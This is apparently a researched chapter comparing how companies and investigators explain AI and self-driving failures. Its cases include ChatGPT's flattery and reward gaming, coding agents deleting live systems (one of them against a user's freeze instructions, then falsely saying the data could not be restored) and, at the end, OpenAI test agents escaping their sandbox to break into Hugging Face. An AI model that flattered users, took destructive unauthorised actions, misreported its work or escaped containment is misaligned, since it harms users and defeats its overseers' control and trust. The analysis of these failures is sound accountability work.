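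Companies explain so little that anyone counting causes has to infer many of them. In 2022 Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, who started the database, proposed a taxonomy for this purpose. Experts use it to label a system's goal, its method and the technical failures that probably caused the harm, marking each cause as known or only possible. The failure categories are all technical, so a count based on them could show how often models learned from biased data but not how often executives launched a product too early.

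### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post days later, it named its decision to launch the update as a cause. According to that post, the update combined several changes, including new ways to use customer feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the reward signal that kept flattery in check.

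Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model at length before its release, reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these subjective impressions against the good results and decided to launch. Willison considered this the biggest mistake, because the company had trusted its metrics over its testers.

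The trial was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval and then tested it for user approval. A model that had learned to flatter people would tend to pass. The testers judged it by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than those of such a small group usually would.

OpenAI wrote that each training change "may have played a part", but it was more certain about the decision to launch, which it called "the wrong call". Engineers can usually prove a technical fault but only argue about a decision. Here the reverse was true, because the people who approved the launch already knew what evidence they had ignored, while proving the technical cause would have required retraining the model.

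The account still leaves out who made the decision, how many testers had doubts and whether the company was trying to meet a deadline. OpenAI also disclosed that it had no launch test for sycophancy (its term for the flattery), although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Launching model after model without such a test was also a choice, but OpenAI presented it as a gap in the process. To address both problems, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over a model's behavior even when the metrics looked good.

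### The goblin habit

A year later, OpenAI traced another habit to a reward signal, this time with more evidence. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Staff measured the increase but did not find it especially alarming. They investigated again when the habit grew much stronger with GPT-5.4.

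This time the investigators found that most mentions of goblins came from answers written with the "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could select. Those answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. The investigators then compared answers the model had given to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words.

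The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training its habit of mentioning goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for further fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, and the investigators found many mentions of goblins in its fine-tuning examples.

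This evidence makes the reward a very likely cause, although OpenAI did not report retraining the same model without it. OpenAI removed the reward for later training and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, so OpenAI gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

OpenAI attributed its models' talk of goblins to how it had trained them. Admitting a training fault is usually damaging for a model developer, but the goblin talk harmed nobody, and the account made the company's researchers look thorough. OpenAI's account of the update that made a model flatter users is better evidence of candor, because the company itself connected that behavior to risks for users' mental health.

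### Two explanations for Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on Musk's social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when people asked about baseball or dogs. In a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also said that its review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

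Press accounts focused more on individual blame. Gold wrote in CNN's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company had blamed a "rogue employee". The passages that 404 Media and Bloomberg Law quoted do not contain that phrase. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

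xAI had blamed an individual before. In February, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. As Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an xAI engineer attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The word "unauthorized" makes a change abnormal by definition, so it is easy to accept as the cause. But by May this was the second such change in three months, which suggests that the weak controls deserved at least as much attention as the person who got around them. xAI's remedies did address the controls. It promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and it began publishing Grok's prompts.

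In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said a code update late on July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company removed lines from the instructions one at a time or in groups to see which ones caused the behavior, a method similar to counterfactual replay. It identified three, including one that told Grok not to be afraid "to offend people who are politically correct" and one that told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.

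The timing supports this account. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, around when Grok began to disown its posts. But Czopek reports that xAI had also added an instruction to Grok's published prompt the previous weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That instruction isn't among the three lines xAI blamed. It may have contributed without being sufficient, like either of the retailer's two changes. Testing this would require running Grok with all four combinations of the old lines and the new instruction.

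Both explanations also leave out that someone at xAI chose to write the old lines, which were plain English sentences about how Grok should talk. By calling them "deprecated code", xAI made a product decision sound like a software fault. Musk had publicly promised to make Grok less like "legacy media", and the instruction about politically incorrect claims followed. In its apology, xAI explained how the instructions got into Grok but said much less about why anyone had wanted a chatbot that talked that way.

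xAI also said the update was "independent of the underlying language model", a sentence reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This correctly describes where xAI had made the change, but it doesn't clear the model. In the experiments xAI described, it varied the instructions. To find out whether the model mattered too, it would have had to give the same lines to a different one.

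Publishing the prompts let outsiders run some tests. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper gave Grok 41 political questions under the prompts xAI had used at different times. By July 11 the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, while the business version, which lacked these instructions, answered much more neutrally. On July 15 xAI went back to a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. The tests show that the instructions affected Grok's politics, but not which instructions led to the praise of Hitler.

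A published prompt also shows only one of the ways a company can control a chatbot. After the February incident, xAI said it had restored the earlier prompt, but in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have adjusted the model by other means. The xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked the company to be open about those methods too.

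### Anthropic's three serving faults

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed Claude's poor answers in August and early September 2025 to separate bugs in its serving software. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made this worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another bug put odd characters or broken code into answers.

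The third bug affected how the software serving Claude selected each token (a word or part of a word). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks from the few most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these, and under some conditions it returned completely wrong results. A workaround from the previous December had hidden the problem. Anthropic reported that the bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, which helps explain why users' complaints were hard to confirm.

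Anthropic said the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone", in a passage that Willison quoted, and denied ever lowering model quality because of demand. But the details it gave also link one bug to an earlier compromise between speed and exactness. Anthropic had chosen the approximate method because the exact one used to be much too slow. During the investigation it found that this was no longer true, so it switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Running Claude on three kinds of hardware was also a choice, and InfoQ reports that outside commenters emphasized how difficult this is.

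These were ordinary engineering choices, consistent with Anthropic's claim that it never made Claude worse on purpose. But they show that a company can describe a decision in detail without counting it as a cause. Anthropic also admitted that it took too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

Outsiders could check part of the account. Anthropic gave code that reproduced the fault to the engineers who had developed the approximate method, and the code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Nobody outside the company could check what Anthropic does when demand is high.

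### Who is to blame when an agent deletes a live system

In three similar failures, an AI agent deleted something people were using, and each time a different kind of party explained why. In one, Amazon both sold the agent and employed the person using it. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the coding agent Kiro change a system in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours.

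In a February 2026 rebuttal, Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that only a tool for tracking cloud costs had failed, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon had earlier told the *Financial Times* that "in both instances, this was user error", but it called the claim that a second outage had affected its cloud business "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

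Amazon and the newspaper disagreed less about the facts of the main incident than about which fact to call the cause. Kiro normally asks for permission before it acts. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and employees told the newspaper that a second person's approval was not required. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made the error, an AI agent made it. Both statements are true, and both the permissions and the agent's choice may well be but-for causes.

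To find out whether the agent made such an outage more likely, Amazon would have to compare how often engineers with and without AI agents damage live systems. The company said it had seen no compelling evidence that AI tools made such incidents more common, but as The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* pointed out, it released no data outsiders could analyze.

The changes Amazon made after the outage suggest a wider cause than one engineer's mistake. It required peer review for access to live systems and trained its staff. Employees said the company had treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and given them the same permissions. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If the employees are right, the decision about permissions clearly contributed to the outage, but nobody has shown that the target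 did. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't mention the permissions or the target.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software. The agent deleted his project's live database despite his instructions to freeze all changes, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion on X and wrote that it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit accepted a missing safeguard in its own product as the problem rather than blaming Lemkin for giving an experimental agent access to live data, but Masad did not explain why the company had sold the agent without that safeguard.

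In the third case, the user wrote the explanation. Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when the tool erased the live site and a database with years of course material. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the software to misidentify which systems were real. Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that would have prevented the deletion.

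Grigorev and Masad each accepted a cause they were responsible for, while Amazon, which controlled most of the possible causes, chose the one that did not involve its product. The three failures differ in detail, so comparing them can't show that any of the explanations was wrong, but it suggests that knowing an agent deleted a live system does little to predict which cause someone will name.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

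Amazon's retail website had four serious outages in one week in March 2026. Amazon said that in one of them, which resembled the retailer's chatbot failure, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". But in the same statement, Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error, which its systems had allowed to have a broader impact than it should have.

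An Amazon briefing note for an internal meeting about outages originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. Under "contributing factors" it mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The *Financial Times* saw both versions of the note, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026).

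The deletion may have been a cover-up or an ordinary correction. Amazon says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. If so, the first draft claimed too much. Amazon also says the *Financial Times* corrected some of its initial assertions. But a missing safeguard could still have contributed to the one incident that involved an AI tool, and Amazon's public statement doesn't discuss that possibility.

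Such disputes also affect incident databases. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the March outages to poorly reviewed AI-generated code and says they affected Amazon's cloud business. Amazon denies both claims. For the December outage, the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) records Amazon's explanation but calls the tool's autonomous actions "central to the events". A researcher counting causes would record two AI failures from the monitor but two user errors from Amazon's statements.

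### Do companies favor technical causes?

The table compares the eight explanations. The layer assigned to each named cause follows this reference's scheme and may differ from the company's own label.

| Failure | Cause the company named | Layer | Decision behind it | Remedy | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flattery, April 2025 | Training changes that together weakened a reward signal | Model | Named: launching despite testers' doubts | Behavior problems can block a launch | They saw the answers, but not the rewards or test results |
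| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Unauthorized change to the prompt | Product decision | Omitted: why one person could make it | Reviews, monitoring, published prompts | Partly, once xAI published the prompts |
| Grok on Hitler, July 2025 | Update that restored old instructions | Product decision | Omitted: why xAI had wanted such instructions | Removed the code, rebuilt the system | Partly, by rerunning published prompts |
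| Replit deletion, July 2025 | Agent able to delete live data | Product decision | Partly named: no separation of databases | Automatic separation | Partly, from the customer's posts |
| Claude's poor answers, August–September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Serving software | Described but not named as a cause: using an approximate method | Exact method | One bug, by running the code |
| Kiro outage, December 2025 | User error in access controls | Product decision | Omitted: giving agents an engineer's permissions | Peer review, training | No |
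| Amazon store outage, March 2026 | Engineer's error after advice based on an old wiki | Data pipeline and user | Omitted: using AI tools before safeguards were ready | New internal guidance | No |
| Goblins, explained April 2026 | Reward for a nerdy personality | Model | Named: rewarding that personality | Removed the reward, filtered the data | They could count goblins, but not inspect the rewards |

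The claim that companies prefer technical causes fits only some of these cases. Anthropic named bugs, and xAI described its old instructions as code. But in May xAI blamed a person's unauthorized act, Amazon twice blamed a user, and OpenAI named its own decision to launch.

More often, in five of the eight cases, the company placed the cause outside the AI product it was selling. xAI blamed the instructions around its model, Anthropic blamed the servers, and Amazon blamed the people using its tools. Narrow faults like these are easy to admit. The three exceptions are OpenAI's two reports and Replit's statement.

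Other Anthropic reports don't fit either pattern. Its 2026 report on Claude Code's problems listed the company's own decision to lower the tool's default reasoning effort among the causes. Later that year, Anthropic withdrew its description of its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures and gave its models' behavior more of the blame. Companies can also be right when they name a convenient cause, and the bugs Anthropic found were real.

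### Why published reports can mislead about the rest

Eight well-known cases can't establish how companies usually explain failures, and neither could a larger set of published reports, because companies choose which reports to publish. For example, a company's investigators might write 100 internal postmortems, honestly naming a technical cause in 50 and a management decision in the other 50. If the company publishes ten of the technical reports and two of the management ones, 83% of the reports outsiders see name a technical cause. Outsiders might conclude that the investigators avoid blaming managers, although all of the bias came from the choice of what to publish.

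The bias could also run the other way, with published reports containing too many bad decisions and too few ordinary bugs. Outsiders had noticed each of the eight failures, at least in part, before the company explained it publicly, so the company had some reason to respond. A decision that upsets hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users is hard to keep quiet, while a technical fault that engineers fix overnight may never need a public explanation. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without seeing the unpublished postmortems.

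Companies may also prefer to publish only after they have found and fixed the cause, which would make failures look easier to explain than they are. In October 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed misbehavior by its agents that it said it could not satisfactorily explain.

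## Self-driving car crashes as explained by companies, courts and safety boards

When a self-driving car injures someone, its maker is rarely the only one to explain why. Police, prosecutors and federal investigators can demand the company's records, and regulators can take its cars off the road. Several parties with different interests have therefore written explanations of the best-known crashes, and readers can compare the causes they name.

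### How Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

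| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
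| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber's car was about 350 feet from the pedestrian when its radar first detected her, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 2.1 seconds. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It then treated her as a new, stationary object or, after tracking her a moment longer, as traffic moving along a lane. Uber also had not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

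By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding one required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such emergencies the car waited one second before acting, in case the prediction was wrong, and did not alert the operator while it waited. If it could still avoid a crash after that second, it would brake as hard as Uber allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

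Volvo had built collision warning and automatic braking into the car. Uber switched both off during tests because Volvo's radar could interfere with its own.

Vasquez streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the trip looking down toward the phone, and last looked up about a second before the impact. She told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet that displayed the software's status, but the tablet's data showed no sign of this.

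### The causes investigators could test

Several of these conditions were probably but-for causes, and the board had evidence for some of them that was much like a counterfactual replay. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organization, tested an ordinary Volvo of the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The board also calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough.

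Uber's simulation is the weakest of these tests. Uber was testing its own product, and it replaced the whole software version, so the simulation can't show which changes mattered. But Herzberg was so close to getting clear of the car that any of several changes could have saved her. Police estimated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second.

The board had only documents and interviews as evidence of the company's role. These showed that Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Through these reviews, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against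 using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the rest.

### The board's probable cause

The board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

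This statement doesn't mention that the software never recognized a pedestrian. The board discussed that failure at length in its findings, but treated it as a limitation that Uber should have managed. It reasoned that experimental software will make mistakes, so the safety of a test depends on whatever catches them.

Hitchcock and Knobe's research on abnormal causes would predict this choice. The board expected the software to fail, while Vasquez broke an explicit rule, so her failure seems the abnormal one. But the board also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times. If people typically stop paying attention in that job, her failure was as predictable as the software's, and the argument for treating the software's failure as a condition to manage rather than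 a cause also applies to hers.

The board's recommendations don't match its ranking of causes either. The probable cause it named was an operator distracted by a phone, but all six recommendations concerned how companies and governments manage the risks of testing. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle agencies and one to Uber. The board evidently thought these changes would do more to prevent another death than telling operators to put away their phones.

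### The criminal case and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors made a sharper distinction between Uber and Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to Jones Day (2019), so the Yavapai County Attorney reviewed the case. In a letter of March 4, 2019, the Yavapai office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to the local office, which no longer had a conflict (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019). The letter gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the prosecutor thought Uber had behaved acceptably or that its failings didn't amount to a crime.

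Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, ten months after the safety board had criticized Uber's safety culture. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and no company executive faced charges.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the crash as an example in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), while Vasquez was still waiting to learn whether she would face charges. Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for the technology's failure despite having had only limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone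 planning it, and Elish thinks it is most likely just after a well-publicized accident, when journalists and officials can see what the operator did but don't yet know how the system works.

The first days after Herzberg's death fit this description. News channels repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, and Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but that Vasquez could face charges. The safety board's preliminary report on the software came out two months later. Elish contrasts this case with that of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of those accidents almost two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced them to the machine, and its operators largely escaped blame.

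The concept fits Vasquez less well than it fits Elish's main examples. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room gave operators misleading information about the reactor. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and working brakes, and she chose to stream a show. But she couldn't control the design of her job, which required her to watch alone for hours for an emergency that the car would not warn her about in time. She may have been responsible for the crash even if she also took some of the blame that belonged to the people who designed the job.

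### What reporters found out about Uber

The safety board described what Uber had failed to do but said less about why. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, re-examined the crash using 48 documents: investigation files, Uber's safety reviews and blog posts, and press reports that drew on former and current employees. He sorted the contributing conditions into structural, organizational, technological, epistemic (what people at the company knew or failed to learn) and cultural sources of risk.

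Press reports add possible motives for decisions that the board explained in technical terms. Uber told the board that it delayed emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. According to reporters, the company had also set a target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and restricted emergency braking within days. Its self-driving division hoped to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018 and to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing it. Reporters also connected the switch to a single operator with pressure to record more miles of autonomous driving, a figure the industry liked to publicize.

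If these accounts are right, the one-second delay in the software was also a product decision, made under a deadline set by leadership. The delay may have been meant to reduce false alarms, to make the ride smoother, or both. The evidence for the smoother-ride explanation is weaker, since much of it comes from unnamed employees who may have had their own reasons to blame management.

The board's explanation was complacency, which grows when a machine rarely fails, but Uber's operators reportedly had to intervene every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash. Perhaps the Tempe route was easier than average, or Vasquez's inattention had other causes.

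Macrae calls his framework provisional. Investigators can use its headings to look for organizational causes, but it doesn't show how much each cause mattered, and Macrae doesn't test whether the crash would have happened without any particular one.

### Two questions about the Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

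According to a company statement reproduced by TipRanks, Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyze the root cause of the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review that day's events and the company's dealings with regulators and the media afterward.

The technical cause was in the software. Fortune (2024) reported that the car wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and began to pull over, without detecting that it was dragging someone. Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, but here the car was following a response that Cruise had designed for a different kind of event.

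Cruise employees tried to show regulators the full video of the crash, but in three meetings a poor internet connection kept it from playing properly, and nobody mentioned that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to Luu's summary of the law firm's report, Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the accident. They told people about the other driver but left out what their own car did next.

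Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. It also concluded, in findings that Cruise published, that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators.

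This is much harsher than anything in the AI companies' own postmortems, even though Cruise paid for the report. Several circumstances made it easier to write. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, and the company needed to win back the regulators' trust. A judge at the state's utilities commission had ordered Cruise to file the report, as Cruise (2024) acknowledged, so the company could hardly keep it confidential. Nine senior figures, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had already left, according to CarScoops, so most of the leadership that the report condemned was gone before it was released.

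The division of the work also left a gap. A cause such as "poor leadership" explains the silence in the meetings, but as Cruise described the two assignments, neither expressly covered whether leadership contributed to the dragging, for example by putting cars into service before they could detect a person underneath them. An engineering report that ends at a classification error and a legal report that begins after the crash can both be thorough without addressing that question.

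Cruise also cut 24% of its staff. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating it, and it faced a possible $1.5 million fine in California, where it had offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission doesn't directly contradict the law firm's findings, because the written report was separate from the meetings where the video froze. But Cruise admitted to prosecutors an intent that its own investigation had not reported.

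### Tesla and the inattentive driver

Tesla sells driver-assistance software to the public. Its customers have the same job Vasquez had, and the company tells them they remain responsible for the car. The first explanation for crashes involving its Autopilot software, including fatal ones, has therefore often been that the driver wasn't paying attention. The safety board partly agreed, listing inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

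The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, instead treated driver inattention as something the product should have prevented. After a long investigation by the agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The stated defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall, updating the software to give drivers more warnings.

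The agency asked in April 2024 whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving, had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect, but it does show that the agency was examining what the software did as well as whether the driver should have stopped it.

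### What Waymo's recalls record

Waymo's taxis have no driver to blame. When they make a mistake, the company can file a recall, telling NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect and how it will fix the defect. The fix is usually a software change across the whole fleet.

In November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls on the same day, one because its vehicles entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, although another account put the number at 3,871. Waymo called the filings voluntary and said they were meant "to strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates" such places, in a statement quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.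 It said the closed-lane problem arose in unusual circumstances and had led to no reported collisions or injuries, and it was still working on a remedy.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways days earlier. It said three Waymo cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", while Waymo described much the same behavior as a fault to correct.

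Waymo's public descriptions of the defects cover what the cars do wrong, but not why its tests hadn't revealed the problem or who decided that the cars were ready for freeways. Recalls are meant to fix defects in vehicles already on the road, so a company has little reason to include this information. Researchers who used recalls to count the causes of self-driving failures would find software in nearly every case, because recalls record what needs to be repaired.

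The omission matters more when a problem returns. Earlier in 2026, Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In December 2025, it recalled its software because cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents occurred after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the corrected software.

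The fix may still have helped. A larger fleet meets more school buses, and people who have read about the problem are more likely to report it, so the number of incidents could rise even as the rate per mile fell. But if the rate hasn't fallen much, "the software passes stopped school buses" described the failure rather than its cause, which may lie in how Waymo tests a correction before declaring it complete. NHTSA can ask for the evidence to settle this, though readers of the original recall could not.

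### How far outside powers changed the recorded cause

| Event | Who explained it | Main cause named | Place of the organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Prosecutors | Operator's conduct | Cleared without reasons |
| Tempe | Safety board | Operator's inattention | Contributing factor |
| Tempe | Macrae | No single cause | Organizational and cultural sources of risk |
| Cruise, the dragging | Technical investigation for Cruise | Misclassified collision | Outside the question asked |
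| Cruise, the disclosures | Law firm for Cruise | Failures of leadership | Main cause |
| Tesla Autopilot | Recall under NHTSA pressure | Too little protection against misuse | Product design only |
| Waymo on freeways | Waymo's recall | Software behavior | Absent |

Outside investigators documented organizational failings, most clearly in Tempe, where the board noted the missing safety plan and the unwatched recordings. But the board still put the operator first among the causes, and the regulator's recalls placed the cause in the product rather than the driver, without extending it to the organization. The only explanation here that made leadership the main cause came from a firm the company had hired, and it concerned a failure to inform regulators rather than a failure of the car.

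The kind of power an investigator has seems to affect its findings as much as whether it has power at all. A prosecutor must identify a person or company that committed a crime, and a vehicle regulator must identify a defect. A safety board can consider anything that contributed to a crash, so it is the most likely of the three to trace the crash to an organization, though even its reports include a paragraph that puts some causes ahead of others.

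These are a few American cases, and investigators chose them because something had gone badly or publicly wrong. Companies might have examined their management after such events anyway. After Herzberg's death, Uber commissioned internal and external safety reviews, and both recommended changes to its organization. Nobody can say whether Uber would have reached the same conclusion as the board by itself, because Arizona had already suspended its tests and the board's investigators were telling Uber about the safety problems they found during their inquiry.

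## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a short explanation that month and two longer ones on August 26, the same day outside researchers published theirs. Public officials have since blamed OpenAI's oversight. Within four months, people had attributed the incident to the models' abilities, their training, a flawed benchmark and the staff who ran the test.

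### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and intended them to work separately. It also left off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure the models' full capabilities.

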